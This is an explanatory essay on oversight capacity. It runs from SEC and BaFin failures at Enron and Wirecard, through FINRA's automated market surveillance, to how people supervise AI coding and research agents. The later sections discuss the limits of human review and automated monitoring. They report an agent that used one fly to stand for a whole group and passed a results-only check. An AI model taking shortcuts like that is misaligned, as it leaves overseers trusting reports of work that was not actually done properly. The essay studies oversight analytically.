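The SEC was short of staff. About 330 people were responsible for the filings of more than 17,000 public companies. In fiscal year 2001 they gave 16 percent of annual reports a full review, either of the whole filing or of its financial statements alone, and 53 percent of companies had gone three years without such a review. The staff gave priority to filings from companies selling shares to the public for the first time, which rose from 805 in 1995 to 1,350 in 2000.

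No plausible increase in staff would have let the SEC investigate every company thoroughly. Powers's team of 19 lawyers and 13 accountants took three months to report on Enron, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Schemes Reflect Culture, Report's Author Says*. That is about eight person-years of work. Doing the same at 17,000 companies would take about 136,000 person-years, and the whole SEC employed about 3,000 people.

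Reading only the largest companies' annual reports was much more manageable. After Enron collapsed, the SEC announced that it would look at the 500 largest companies' reports every year. By August 2002 it had screened more than 400 of them and sent comments on about 100. It could presumably have done this earlier by giving less attention to new companies.

Lack of capacity therefore explains why the SEC could not investigate Enron in depth, but explains less well why nobody there read Enron's reports for three years. It doesn't explain the failures of Andersen, which depended on Enron for fees, or of the board, whose directors deferred to managers. The SEC relied on both to do the checking that it had no staff for, so when they failed, almost no checks on Enron remained.

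FREP looks even smaller, with the equivalent of 14.7 full-time staff to examine 548 companies, or one for every 37. Yet ESMA judged that FREP and BaFin both had adequate resources and had put enough people on Wirecard. This seems a little generous, because ESMA also found that FREP's examiners had a heavy workload and that the 2014 examination took 19.5 months instead of the usual eight, partly because they were busy with other companies. But ESMA thought the delays probably made no difference to the result, and that seems right, since the examiners had enough time to telephone a whistle-blower.

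Better targeting might have brought Wirecard back under examination, though a second examination like the first might also have found nothing. FREP kept a pool of companies with risk factors and drew 40 percent of them at random each year. ESMA concluded that Wirecard belonged in the pool for its 2015, 2016 and 2017 accounts, but FREP left it out, even though BaFin had suggested including it. Three separate draws would have given Wirecard a 78 percent chance of being picked at least once. FREP's staff also missed the first Financial Times articles because they did not subscribe to the paper.

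Deference and divided responsibility explain much more of the German failure. FREP saw itself as talking to companies "as equals", and ESMA found that FREP's examiners lacked professional scepticism about the allegations. ESMA found no sign that FREP had improper ties to Wirecard or EY, but some members of the BaFin team that watched for market abuse had traded in Wirecard shares.

BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but FREP told BaFin too little about that work to raise any. In May 2020, after KPMG had failed to verify the escrow balance, BaFin twice concluded that it had no such doubts. It opened its own examination on July 24, a month after Wirecard went bankrupt. Neither body could order a forensic investigation. Both had to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but they had few ways to gather evidence on whether a rumour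 justified suspicion.

BaFin also failed to share information internally. One team knew of a complaint that raised doubts about Wirecard's accounting but did not pass it to the accounting team, because the complaint seemed relevant only to others.

Worse, the overseers took reassurance from one another and from outsiders, none of whom had seen the money Wirecard claimed to have. In 2016 FREP treated EY's approval of the 2015 accounts and BaFin's investigation of the short sellers as points in Wirecard's favour. In spring 2019 it noted that German newspapers had mostly ignored the latest accusations, that the share price had hardly reacted, and that Japan's SoftBank planned to invest €900 million.

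Suppose three overseers would each catch a fraud half the time. If they work independently, all three miss it one time in eight. If the second and third follow the first, all three miss it half the time, so three approvals provide no more assurance than one.

ESMA admits that its reviewers could not entirely put aside what they knew by 2020. FREP and BaFin had hundreds of companies to watch, and most accusations against those companies may have been false. Even so, it would have been reasonable at the time to talk to the whistle-blower and ask for a proper version of the one-page report, which were two of the easiest checks available.

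### How much fraud stays hidden?

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to estimate how often auditors and regulators miss fraud, which two famous cases can't show. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, whose clients all had to find new auditors in 2002. The new auditors, investors and journalists had good reason to examine these companies closely, so frauds that had begun earlier were more likely to come to light there than at other companies.

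Let a be the share of Andersen's former clients at which someone then uncovered a fraud, and r the share at other companies. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, any difference must come from detection. Even the closest scrutiny can find no more than all the frauds, so:

share of frauds detected in normal times ≤ r / a

For example, if fraud came to light at 9 percent of Andersen's clients and 3 percent of other companies, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds, and less than a third if some frauds at Andersen's clients stayed hidden.

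Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that only about a third of corporate frauds are caught in normal times. They estimate that in an average year 10 percent of large American public companies are committing securities fraud, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent. Among 500 such companies, about 50 would be committing fraud, and in normal times only about 17 of those would ever be caught.

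The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud twice as often, the same figures would mean that normal scrutiny detects up to two-thirds of frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales defend the assumption with evidence that the two groups were similar before the collapse. Their estimate also includes many frauds that were probably far smaller than Enron's, and a huge fraud may be harder to hide for long.

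If the estimate is roughly right, the frauds at Enron and Wirecard were unusually large, but frauds commonly go undetected for years. The estimate also implies that closer scrutiny can uncover about three times as many frauds, at least for a while and at companies that everyone already suspects.

### Punishments and reforms

Fastow was sentenced to six years in prison, and Jeffrey Skilling, a former Enron chief executive, served about twelve. A jury also convicted the chairman, Kenneth Lay, who died before sentencing. Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned that conviction in 2005, but by then it had ended Andersen's audit business.

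Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, went on trial in Munich in December 2022 and denied the charges. Its chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, had fled the country. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years, a mild penalty compared with Andersen's collapse. With only four very large accounting firms left, regulators may hesitate to threaten one of them with closure.

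In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, who until then had mostly regulated themselves. The act also bars firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, requires the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and requires the SEC to review every public company's filings at least once every three years. The review requirement addresses the gap in Enron's reviews, but reviewing filings still can't show that a bank account exists.

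The German government addressed the divided responsibility by ending its agreement with FREP from December 31, 2021, and giving BaFin all examinations of company accounts, with new powers to demand information and search premises. German law now also forbids BaFin's employees to trade in shares of the companies they supervise. These changes fit the causes ESMA identified better than hiring more examiners for FREP would have.

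It is hard to tell whether either set of reforms has reduced fraud, because the number of frauds discovered depends on both how many companies commit fraud and what share of them get caught. If a reform halves the number of frauds and doubles the chance of detection, the count stays the same. Similarly, the falling deficiency rates in the PCAOB's inspections could mean that audits have improved or that inspectors are catching fewer of the deficiencies.

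In both the United States and Germany, companies still pay their own auditors, although American law now puts independent directors on the audit committee in charge of hiring them, rather than managers. Neither country has adopted the combination of changes that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat.

One of those changes, repeating some of the auditors' checks, would also be the most direct way to learn whether the reforms worked. Each year, a regulator could choose a few dozen large companies at random and have a second firm confirm their main balances directly with banks and customers. Comparing the second firm's results with the original audits would show how often auditors still accept false evidence, without waiting for another accounting firm to collapse.

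## How do regulators watch trading that is too fast for people to follow?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Its computers processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025. An event is a record such as a new order, a cancellation or a trade. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it had about 3,700 employees at the end of that year, or one for every 240 million daily events. Only some of them watch trading, while others examine the 3,200 member firms, register brokers or run a forum for settling disputes.

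The table combines that report with FINRA's *Key Statistics* and the staff numbers in FINRA's latest budget summary (FINRA, 2026). Referrals are cases of suspected misconduct that FINRA passed to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

| Year | Market events a day (billions) | Budgeted staff | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 336.6 | 3,736 | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 521.0 | 3,980 | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546.1 | 4,200 | 1,935 |
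| 2024 | 716.0 | 4,342 | 1,369 |
| 2025 | 884.9 | 4,382 | 1,729 |

Over these four years, daily events grew 2.6 times and FINRA's budgeted staff grew by 17 percent, which implies a scaling exponent below 0.2. After a buyout in 2025, FINRA budgeted for only 3,812 people in 2026, almost the same as in 2021.

Counting events exaggerates the growth in what regulators must oversee, because trading programs constantly update the prices they offer. The median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Completed stock trades grew much more slowly. They averaged 112 million a day in 2025, 57 percent more than in 2022, according to a letter from FINRA to the SEC (2026). But budgeted staff grew by only 10 percent in that time, more slowly than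 even completed trades.

Much of FINRA's data comes from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in American stocks and options. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times what its planners had expected in 2016. Its budget for 2026 is about $156 million, or roughly one dollar for every million events at the 2024 volume. The budget excludes what brokers spend recording and reporting their orders.

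### From an order to an investigation

Suppose a customer asks her broker to sell 1,000 shares, and the broker sends the order to an exchange. The broker and the exchange each report what they did and when, using synchronised clocks. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) links these reports into a single history, from the customer's instruction to the sale or cancellation. Because both the sender and the receiver report the order, a false or missing record should produce a mismatch. The CAT also gives each customer a code, so investigators can follow one person's trading across several brokers.

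Before the CAT, regulators had to piece these histories together from separate sources, a process the SEC describes as slow and prone to error. FINRA's previous database did not receive orders directly from exchanges and contained no options data. Another system, which regulators still use, covers only completed trades.

Cancelled orders matter because of spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. For example, a trader who wants to buy 500 shares cheaply might first offer to sell 50,000. Other traders' programs respond to the apparent heavy selling by lowering their prices. He then buys his 500 shares and cancels the large order. A record of completed trades would show only an ordinary small purchase.

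With the full history, a program can search for large orders that someone cancelled just after trading in the opposite direction. Honest traders often cancel orders, so a single match proves little, but 300 matches from one trader in a month are much harder to explain as honest trading. FINRA also uses the data to look for insider trading and for brokers who trade ahead of their customers or fail to get them the best available terms.

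The programs send an alert to a person when a trading pattern is suspicious enough to pass a set threshold. Suppose a program scores the day's trading by 10 million customers, of whom 100 are manipulating prices. With a low threshold, it flags 90 of the manipulators but also 1 percent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. With a high threshold, it flags 60 manipulators and 400 others. A team that can examine 500 alerts a day has to use the high threshold, so it misses 40 manipulators.

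If the number of customers grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the same threshold produces 4,600 alerts. The team can keep its workload constant by raising the threshold until it gets 500 again, but it then misses an even larger share of the manipulators unless the tests improve. Grouping alerts also reduces the workload, since 300 alerts about one trader can become a single case.

The number of manipulators a threshold misses is also hard to measure. In the example, the 40 missed manipulators are 1 in 250,000 of the customers below the threshold. By the sampling formula, investigators would have to examine about 750,000 of these customers, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one manipulator.

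Traders who know or guess the threshold can stay below it. According to eflow, a surveillance software company, FINRA has warned brokers about schemes that traders spread over several days to avoid same-day alerts. The company adds that firms can miss coordinated trading if they review each customer separately.

People take over after the alert. An analyst checks for an innocent explanation, and investigators may ask brokers for customers' names and further records. FINRA conducted more than 6,500 investigations and examinations for cause in 2025, some probably prompted by complaints or tips. It barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. FINRA can discipline only its member firms and people who work for them, so it must refer other suspects elsewhere. It made about one referral for every 130 billion events.

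Referrals stayed roughly flat while events multiplied, perhaps because misconduct did not increase or because FINRA could handle only so many cases. As with the audit deficiencies, we can't tell which from the totals.

People also have to write the tests, and a new kind of manipulation may need a new test. FINRA says its headcount, excluding technology staff, has been essentially flat for 15 years. Technology now takes 30 percent of its operating budget. Some of the work has therefore moved from people who read records to people who build and maintain the systems.

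### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their reconstruction of the events nearly five months later, on September 30. They traced the collapse to a large investor's automated program, which had sold $4.1 billion of stock-index futures when the market was already volatile.

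Missing records made this work harder. According to FINRA, the SEC later said that the existing data wasn't enough to accurately reconstruct the order books on exchanges and other trading venues. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the CAT. They declared it complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. They accused him of using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. The official reconstruction had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

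Better stock-market records would not have helped regulators catch Sarao sooner, because he traded futures on a single exchange, which had a complete record of his orders. The CAT still doesn't cover futures. According to the criminal complaint, the exchange had already questioned him about some of his orders. Congress did not explicitly ban spoofing until July 2010, two months after the crash, so regulators had less reason to search for it systematically. Order records are of limited use until someone decides which patterns are violations and investigates the orders that match.

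### Stopping trades without waiting for a person

Reviewing trades afterward lets regulators punish a manipulator, but it is too late to stop a crash that lasts half an hour. Exchanges and brokers therefore use automatic controls.

The simplest method is a trading halt. During the Flash Crash, the futures exchange's computers detected that further sales could cause prices to cascade downwards and paused trading for five seconds. No official could have studied the market and made that decision in time. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to recover.

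American stock exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. They stop for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The first two halts don't apply late in the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. They gave people time to reconsider but couldn't remove the reason for selling.

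Price bands limit trading in individual shares. For most large companies' shares, exchanges don't allow trades more than 5 percent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes, except near the close, when the band is wider. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because the band follows the recent average, a price can still fall a long way if it falls gradually.

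Automatic pauses can also make trading harder. On August 24, 2015, they stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They couldn't do this reliably while trading in the funds or the shares they held kept stopping.

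Brokers must also check orders before they reach an exchange. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject orders if:

- they would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- their price or size looks like a mistake
- they look like accidental duplicates

The broker sets the limits, controls the software and reviews it regularly. Because regulators delegate this oversight, their effort depends mainly on the number of brokers and the complexity of the brokers' systems.

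The rule was already in force on August 1, 2012, when Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its technicians had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and an old program started up by mistake on the eighth. The program sent millions of orders to the market in response to 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

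The SEC's 2013 order against Knight shows why people did not stop the faulty trading. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A screen displayed the firm's positions, but staff had to notice any problem themselves. They then made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

An automatic limit could have prevented nearly all of this. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in about a second. Knight had lost the money long before any regulator could act, and a rival soon took over the company. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

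These controls are good at catching extremes of price, size and speed, but they do little against someone who stays within the limits, as a careful spoofer does. A broker's controls also don't cover orders that its customer sends through another broker. Regulators can use the audit trail to detect such tricks, but only afterwards.

### The case against Jane Street

In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, an American trading firm, of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares called Bank Nifty. SEBI temporarily barred the firm from trading in India and ordered it to hand over ₹48.43 billion (about $567 million) in alleged unlawful gains. It made this interim order without first hearing the firm's side.

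The alleged scheme used two connected markets. SEBI says Jane Street bought bank shares and related futures to hold up the index while it built large positions in options that would pay off if the index fell, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. Such a strategy makes money if the options gain more than the shares and futures lose.

The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) gives SEBI's figures for January 2023 to March 2025. Jane Street made ₹44,358 crore on index options and lost ₹7,687 crore on futures and shares, for a net profit of ₹36,671 crore. SEBI alleges that only part of this was unlawful, and focuses on 21 days when options expired. The figures don't prove manipulation, because a legitimate hedge can also lose money in one market while making it in another.

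Jane Street denies manipulating the market and has called its trading ordinary arbitrage, or profiting from price differences between related markets. It deposited the money in an escrow account, and SEBI lifted the ban. The firm had still not resumed trading in India in September 2025, according to Republic Business' *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025). It repeated its denial before an appeals tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

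The firm's strongest point is that two earlier reviews reached a different conclusion. India's National Stock Exchange examined the firm's trading in November 2024, and SEBI's own surveillance department did so the next month. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, neither found proof that the firm had moved the index to profit from its options. But these reviews covered only 16 and 17 months of the 27-month period in SEBI's order.

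Jane Street believes that a complaint by a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates prompted SEBI to look again, and wants to see the correspondence. It has also asked for detailed order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI says it has supplied the material it relied on, and that the other traders' identities are irrelevant because it does not allege that Jane Street colluded with them. It called the amount of data requested "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026).

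The tribunal heard arguments about the documents in October 2026 and set its ruling for October 21, according to Mint. The ruling will settle only what SEBI must disclose. More than a year after its interim order, SEBI was still investigating and had made no final finding of manipulation.

A computer can find days when a firm bought shares while holding options that would gain if the shares fell. It can't easily establish why the firm did both, and the case depends on that. If the firm's account is right, SEBI returned to the matter because a rival complained, even though its surveillance department already had trading data. Complicated cases like this one can occupy many people for years, so a surveillance system that needs little labour per event may still need a great deal per serious dispute.

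### The fight over the American audit trail

The CAT has been controversial since regulators began planning it. In 2016 the SEC estimated it would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, over four times as much. Trading volumes had grown much faster than expected, which raised the cost of storing and processing the data.

FINRA also blames the way the CAT's owners run it. The owners are the exchanges and FINRA itself, and each has one vote, for a total of 28. Important decisions need 19 votes. Four groups of exchanges control 21 of the votes, and as few as two groups can block a decision. FINRA has only one vote, although it oversees trading away from exchanges, which makes up more than 40 percent of stock trading. Brokers help pay for the CAT but have no vote.

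In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 plan for sharing the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail database. The court found the plan arbitrary but left the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary plan under which exchanges and FINRA together pay a third, buyers' brokers pay a third, and sellers' brokers pay a third. Brokers' payments end in March 2028. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the new plan. In July 2026 the court declined to suspend it while the case continued (Eleventh Circuit's *American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026)).

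Critics object on privacy grounds that the government should not collect records of the investments of people it does not suspect of anything. The American Securities Association (2025) called the collection of every investor's personal and financial information "wrongful". The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) says that Congress never authorised the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC maintains that existing law allows it to require one.

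The SEC has addressed much of the privacy objection. In 2020 it allowed the CAT to operate without social security numbers, and in February 2025 it dropped the requirement to collect Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the CAT's owners delete the personal details they already held. The customer codes remain, so programs can still follow one person's trading, but an investigator who wants a name has to ask a broker for it. This adds work for each investigation rather than for each event, which seems worth it to remove such sensitive information.

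Critics also want the CAT to collect less. Some trading firms want to end the requirement that both the sender and the exchange report an order sent to an exchange. That would save money but might remove a useful check on the accuracy of the records. The SEC has already allowed cheaper storage and slower linking of orders, which probably matters little for investigations that take months. These changes and others cut the 2025 budget to $188 million and the 2026 budget to $156 million. A plan from December 2025 would save another $55 million to $73 million a year, according to National Law Review, and the SEC approved a version of it in March 2026. Grygo writes in *SEC implements cost savings plan for CAT system* that some people fear the cuts are "the beginning of the end" for the CAT.

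On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for running it with money from Congress (SEC, 2026). Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as before. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC considered the database necessary but found it hard to run with so many owners. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, supports the change. A single agency would then decide what data to collect and have to justify the cost, although Congress could cut the funding in any year.

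### How far human effort can fall behind

Market surveillance is the clearest case so far in which the activity being overseen grew quickly while the number of overseers hardly changed. It is stronger evidence than the IRS's falling staff numbers because computers examine an enormous number of orders that people would never have read. But nobody knows what share of manipulation the computers detect, so the case shows only that human effort can stay small.

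Regulators can use programs to watch this trading for two reasons. First, traders act through orders, and each order has the same few standard items, including the share, price, quantity, time and customer, so a program can compare billions of orders. Second, regulators know what many violations look like. For example, they can describe spoofing as a sequence of orders and search for it every day at little extra cost. When the meaning of a pattern is in dispute, as in the Jane Street case, people have to assess it.

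Some actions by AI agents, such as payments and permission changes, could fit standard records of this kind. But an agent can also write a program or persuade a person, and no short list of fields would capture the possible effects. Automated monitoring of AI agents therefore has to handle actions that are harder to describe than a stock order, and violations that nobody has seen before.

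## How much human oversight do AI agents get today?

Most figures on how many AI agents are running come from the companies that run them, because no regulator keeps an audit trail of agents' actions like the one American regulators keep for stock orders. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. That figure is hard to interpret because one agent may spend hours on a research project while another runs for a minute to look something up.

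Agents' output is a little easier to count, at least in programming. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People make commits too, so these figures don't measure how many agents there are. According to the same article, human review of code has become the constraint on how fast work gets done inside Anthropic.

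Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software, where programmers were already checking each other's work before AI agents arrived.

### How developers supervise coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of files an agent may never delete. They agreed on a plan with the agent, sometimes after several drafts. Some occasionally watched it work, but the developers put most of their effort into reviewing the result.

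Most developers never made a point of following an agent's reasoning as it worked, partly because they had divided their projects into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. When an agent went off course, one developer found it easier to stop it and start again with a better prompt than to correct it midway.

Developers relied heavily on shortcuts in their reviews. Many read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, although tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and the agent had sometimes written the tests itself. They also skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes for anything that looked odd.

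The developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

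Some of this is a sensible choice about what to review. One developer read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes built for a demonstration. A faulty prototype does little damage unless someone later builds a product on it.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers. Agents have since taken on much larger tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A developer who hands over such a task gets back two days' work to review at once.

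Users also seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Experienced users let the agent act without asking permission more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving each action to intervening when something looked wrong. This may still be good oversight, because someone who has to approve every request soon stops reading them. But the number of interruptions doesn't show how many serious errors these users let through.

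### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company as its output grew. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of this mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program.

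The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per engineer roughly doubled by the tenth month. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and kept rising with use. At the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and a larger share of their reviews were approvals without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did.

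Suppose the company had produced 100 pull requests a week before and 200 afterwards. At these review rates, people would have reviewed 89 before and 136 afterwards, an increase of about half. The number not reviewed by a person would have risen from 11 to 64, almost six times as many. Human reviews therefore grew with output to the power of about 0.6. Like most of the earlier exponents, this one covers only checking by people, and a bare approval counts as a full review.

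Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and fixes after merging stayed flat. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the human reviews may never have caught much. But reversals and fixes only reflect problems that someone notices fairly soon. They would not yet reveal a security hole that nobody has exploited, or a design that will be hard to change in three years.

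The company is an unusually favourable case, because it put no limit on its developers' use of AI. The developers also chose when to start using it, so He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. The extra load on reviewers is the same whatever the cause, because somebody has to review each pull request or let it through.

Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Developers complained of more and larger pull requests, and of people who submitted AI-written code without taking responsibility for it.

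Among reviewers who had worked before AI-written code arrived, 71 percent said they now concentrated more on broad questions, such as the purpose and design of a change, while 14 percent disagreed. This could be an improvement if software reliably catches the small errors. But 44 percent said authors now discussed designs with them less in advance, while 20 percent disagreed. Reviewers may therefore first see a design after an agent has built it.

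In the survey, developers who used AI to help with reviews did not find it any easier to keep up. This suggests that buying a review tool won't solve the problem by itself, though it doesn't show that the tools are useless, because the people with the most to review may be the most likely to use them. Respondents thought it helped more when the company gave people time for review and when authors had to clean up their code before submitting it. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put their code through a round of AI review before any coworker sees it, which moves work from reviewers to authors.

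Organisations disagree about how much human review to require. Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, requires a person to review every pull request. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

### A correct answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh did fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory for the research institute Data & Society. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they report that researchers there found it harder to tell whether agents had done scientific work properly than to check code, which at least comes with tests. The team builds repeatable test tasks, runs agents on them, and examines the results and logs afterwards, rather than supervising agents as they carry out the laboratory's daily work.

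In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its final figures were within the permitted margin of error, so the agent would have passed an automatic check. When the researchers examined its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

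An examiner who checked only results, even the result of every run, would have judged this agent reliable and might then have trusted it with flies that varied more.

Reviewing the method takes much longer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it, probably longer than looking up the answer.

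Some shortcuts keep the essential part of the check. For a task that involved tracking a fly's legs, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the plotted lines do not alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A glance at the plot rules out many errors, but it would miss labels that are off by one video frame, because the plot would still look normal.

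### How many agents can one person supervise?

Nobody seems to have a good measurement of how many agents one person can supervise well. The studies of developers describe workloads and habits, but none varies the number of agents to see when people start missing errors. An experiment could do this by giving some people five agents and others 20 or 100, planting known faults in the agents' work, and counting how many each person catches.

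Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit. If an agent works for w minutes before it needs attention, and each check takes c minutes, one person can keep up with at most:

(w + c) / c agents

If each agent works for 45 minutes between checks and each check takes five minutes, one person can oversee at most ten agents. If a proper check takes half an hour, as with the log of the question about presidents, the limit falls to two or three. A person who glances at each result for ten seconds can keep up with 271. Reports that someone manages hundreds of agents therefore mean little unless we know what the checks involve.

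If each person supervised ten agents, 30,000 agents would require 3,000 people on duty at any time. Staffing that around the clock would take about 12,600 people working 40-hour weeks. Few companies would pay for this, so at that scale people can examine only a sample of the work, or whatever an AI monitor flags.

The limit may also shrink over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. People stop paying attention when they approve one request after another, and they lose the skill to judge a task they no longer do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared to take over when they are finally needed.

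Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from short studies of AI chatbots, so we can't tell from it how quickly agent supervisors would lose these skills. Still, Mitchell and colleagues propose cheap precautions. Companies can rotate people out of supervision, have them keep doing some of the work themselves, and make agents pause for approval only at important decisions, so that requests are rare enough to be worth reading.

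From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require companies to make human oversight possible for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these largely leave open whether anyone can realistically do this for every decision.

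### Outside evaluators

A company can see and stop all of its own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that once those agents deal with other companies' agents, the company can no longer see and stop all the agents involved. Failures can then arise between agents that no single company controls. Companies also have commercial reasons to be lenient with themselves, which is the usual argument for an outside overseer.

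The outside bodies that test or regulate AI models are small compared with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which each employ thousands of people. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Independent evaluators such as METR were smaller still.

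This comparison makes the outside bodies look weaker than they are, because they examine models rather than agents. There are few advanced models, and tens of thousands of agents may run on the same one or several, so a hundred specialists could study each important model in some depth. But testing a model doesn't reveal what instructions, tools and passwords a company later gives to the agents built on it, and nobody at these bodies routinely watches agents at work inside companies.

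*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tried to estimate how many people a public body would need. It compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, including those for aircraft, medical software, the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, radio devices and companies' annual reports. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a few large firms dominated the industry. Private auditors did more where there were many products to check and the tests were standard, as with radio devices.

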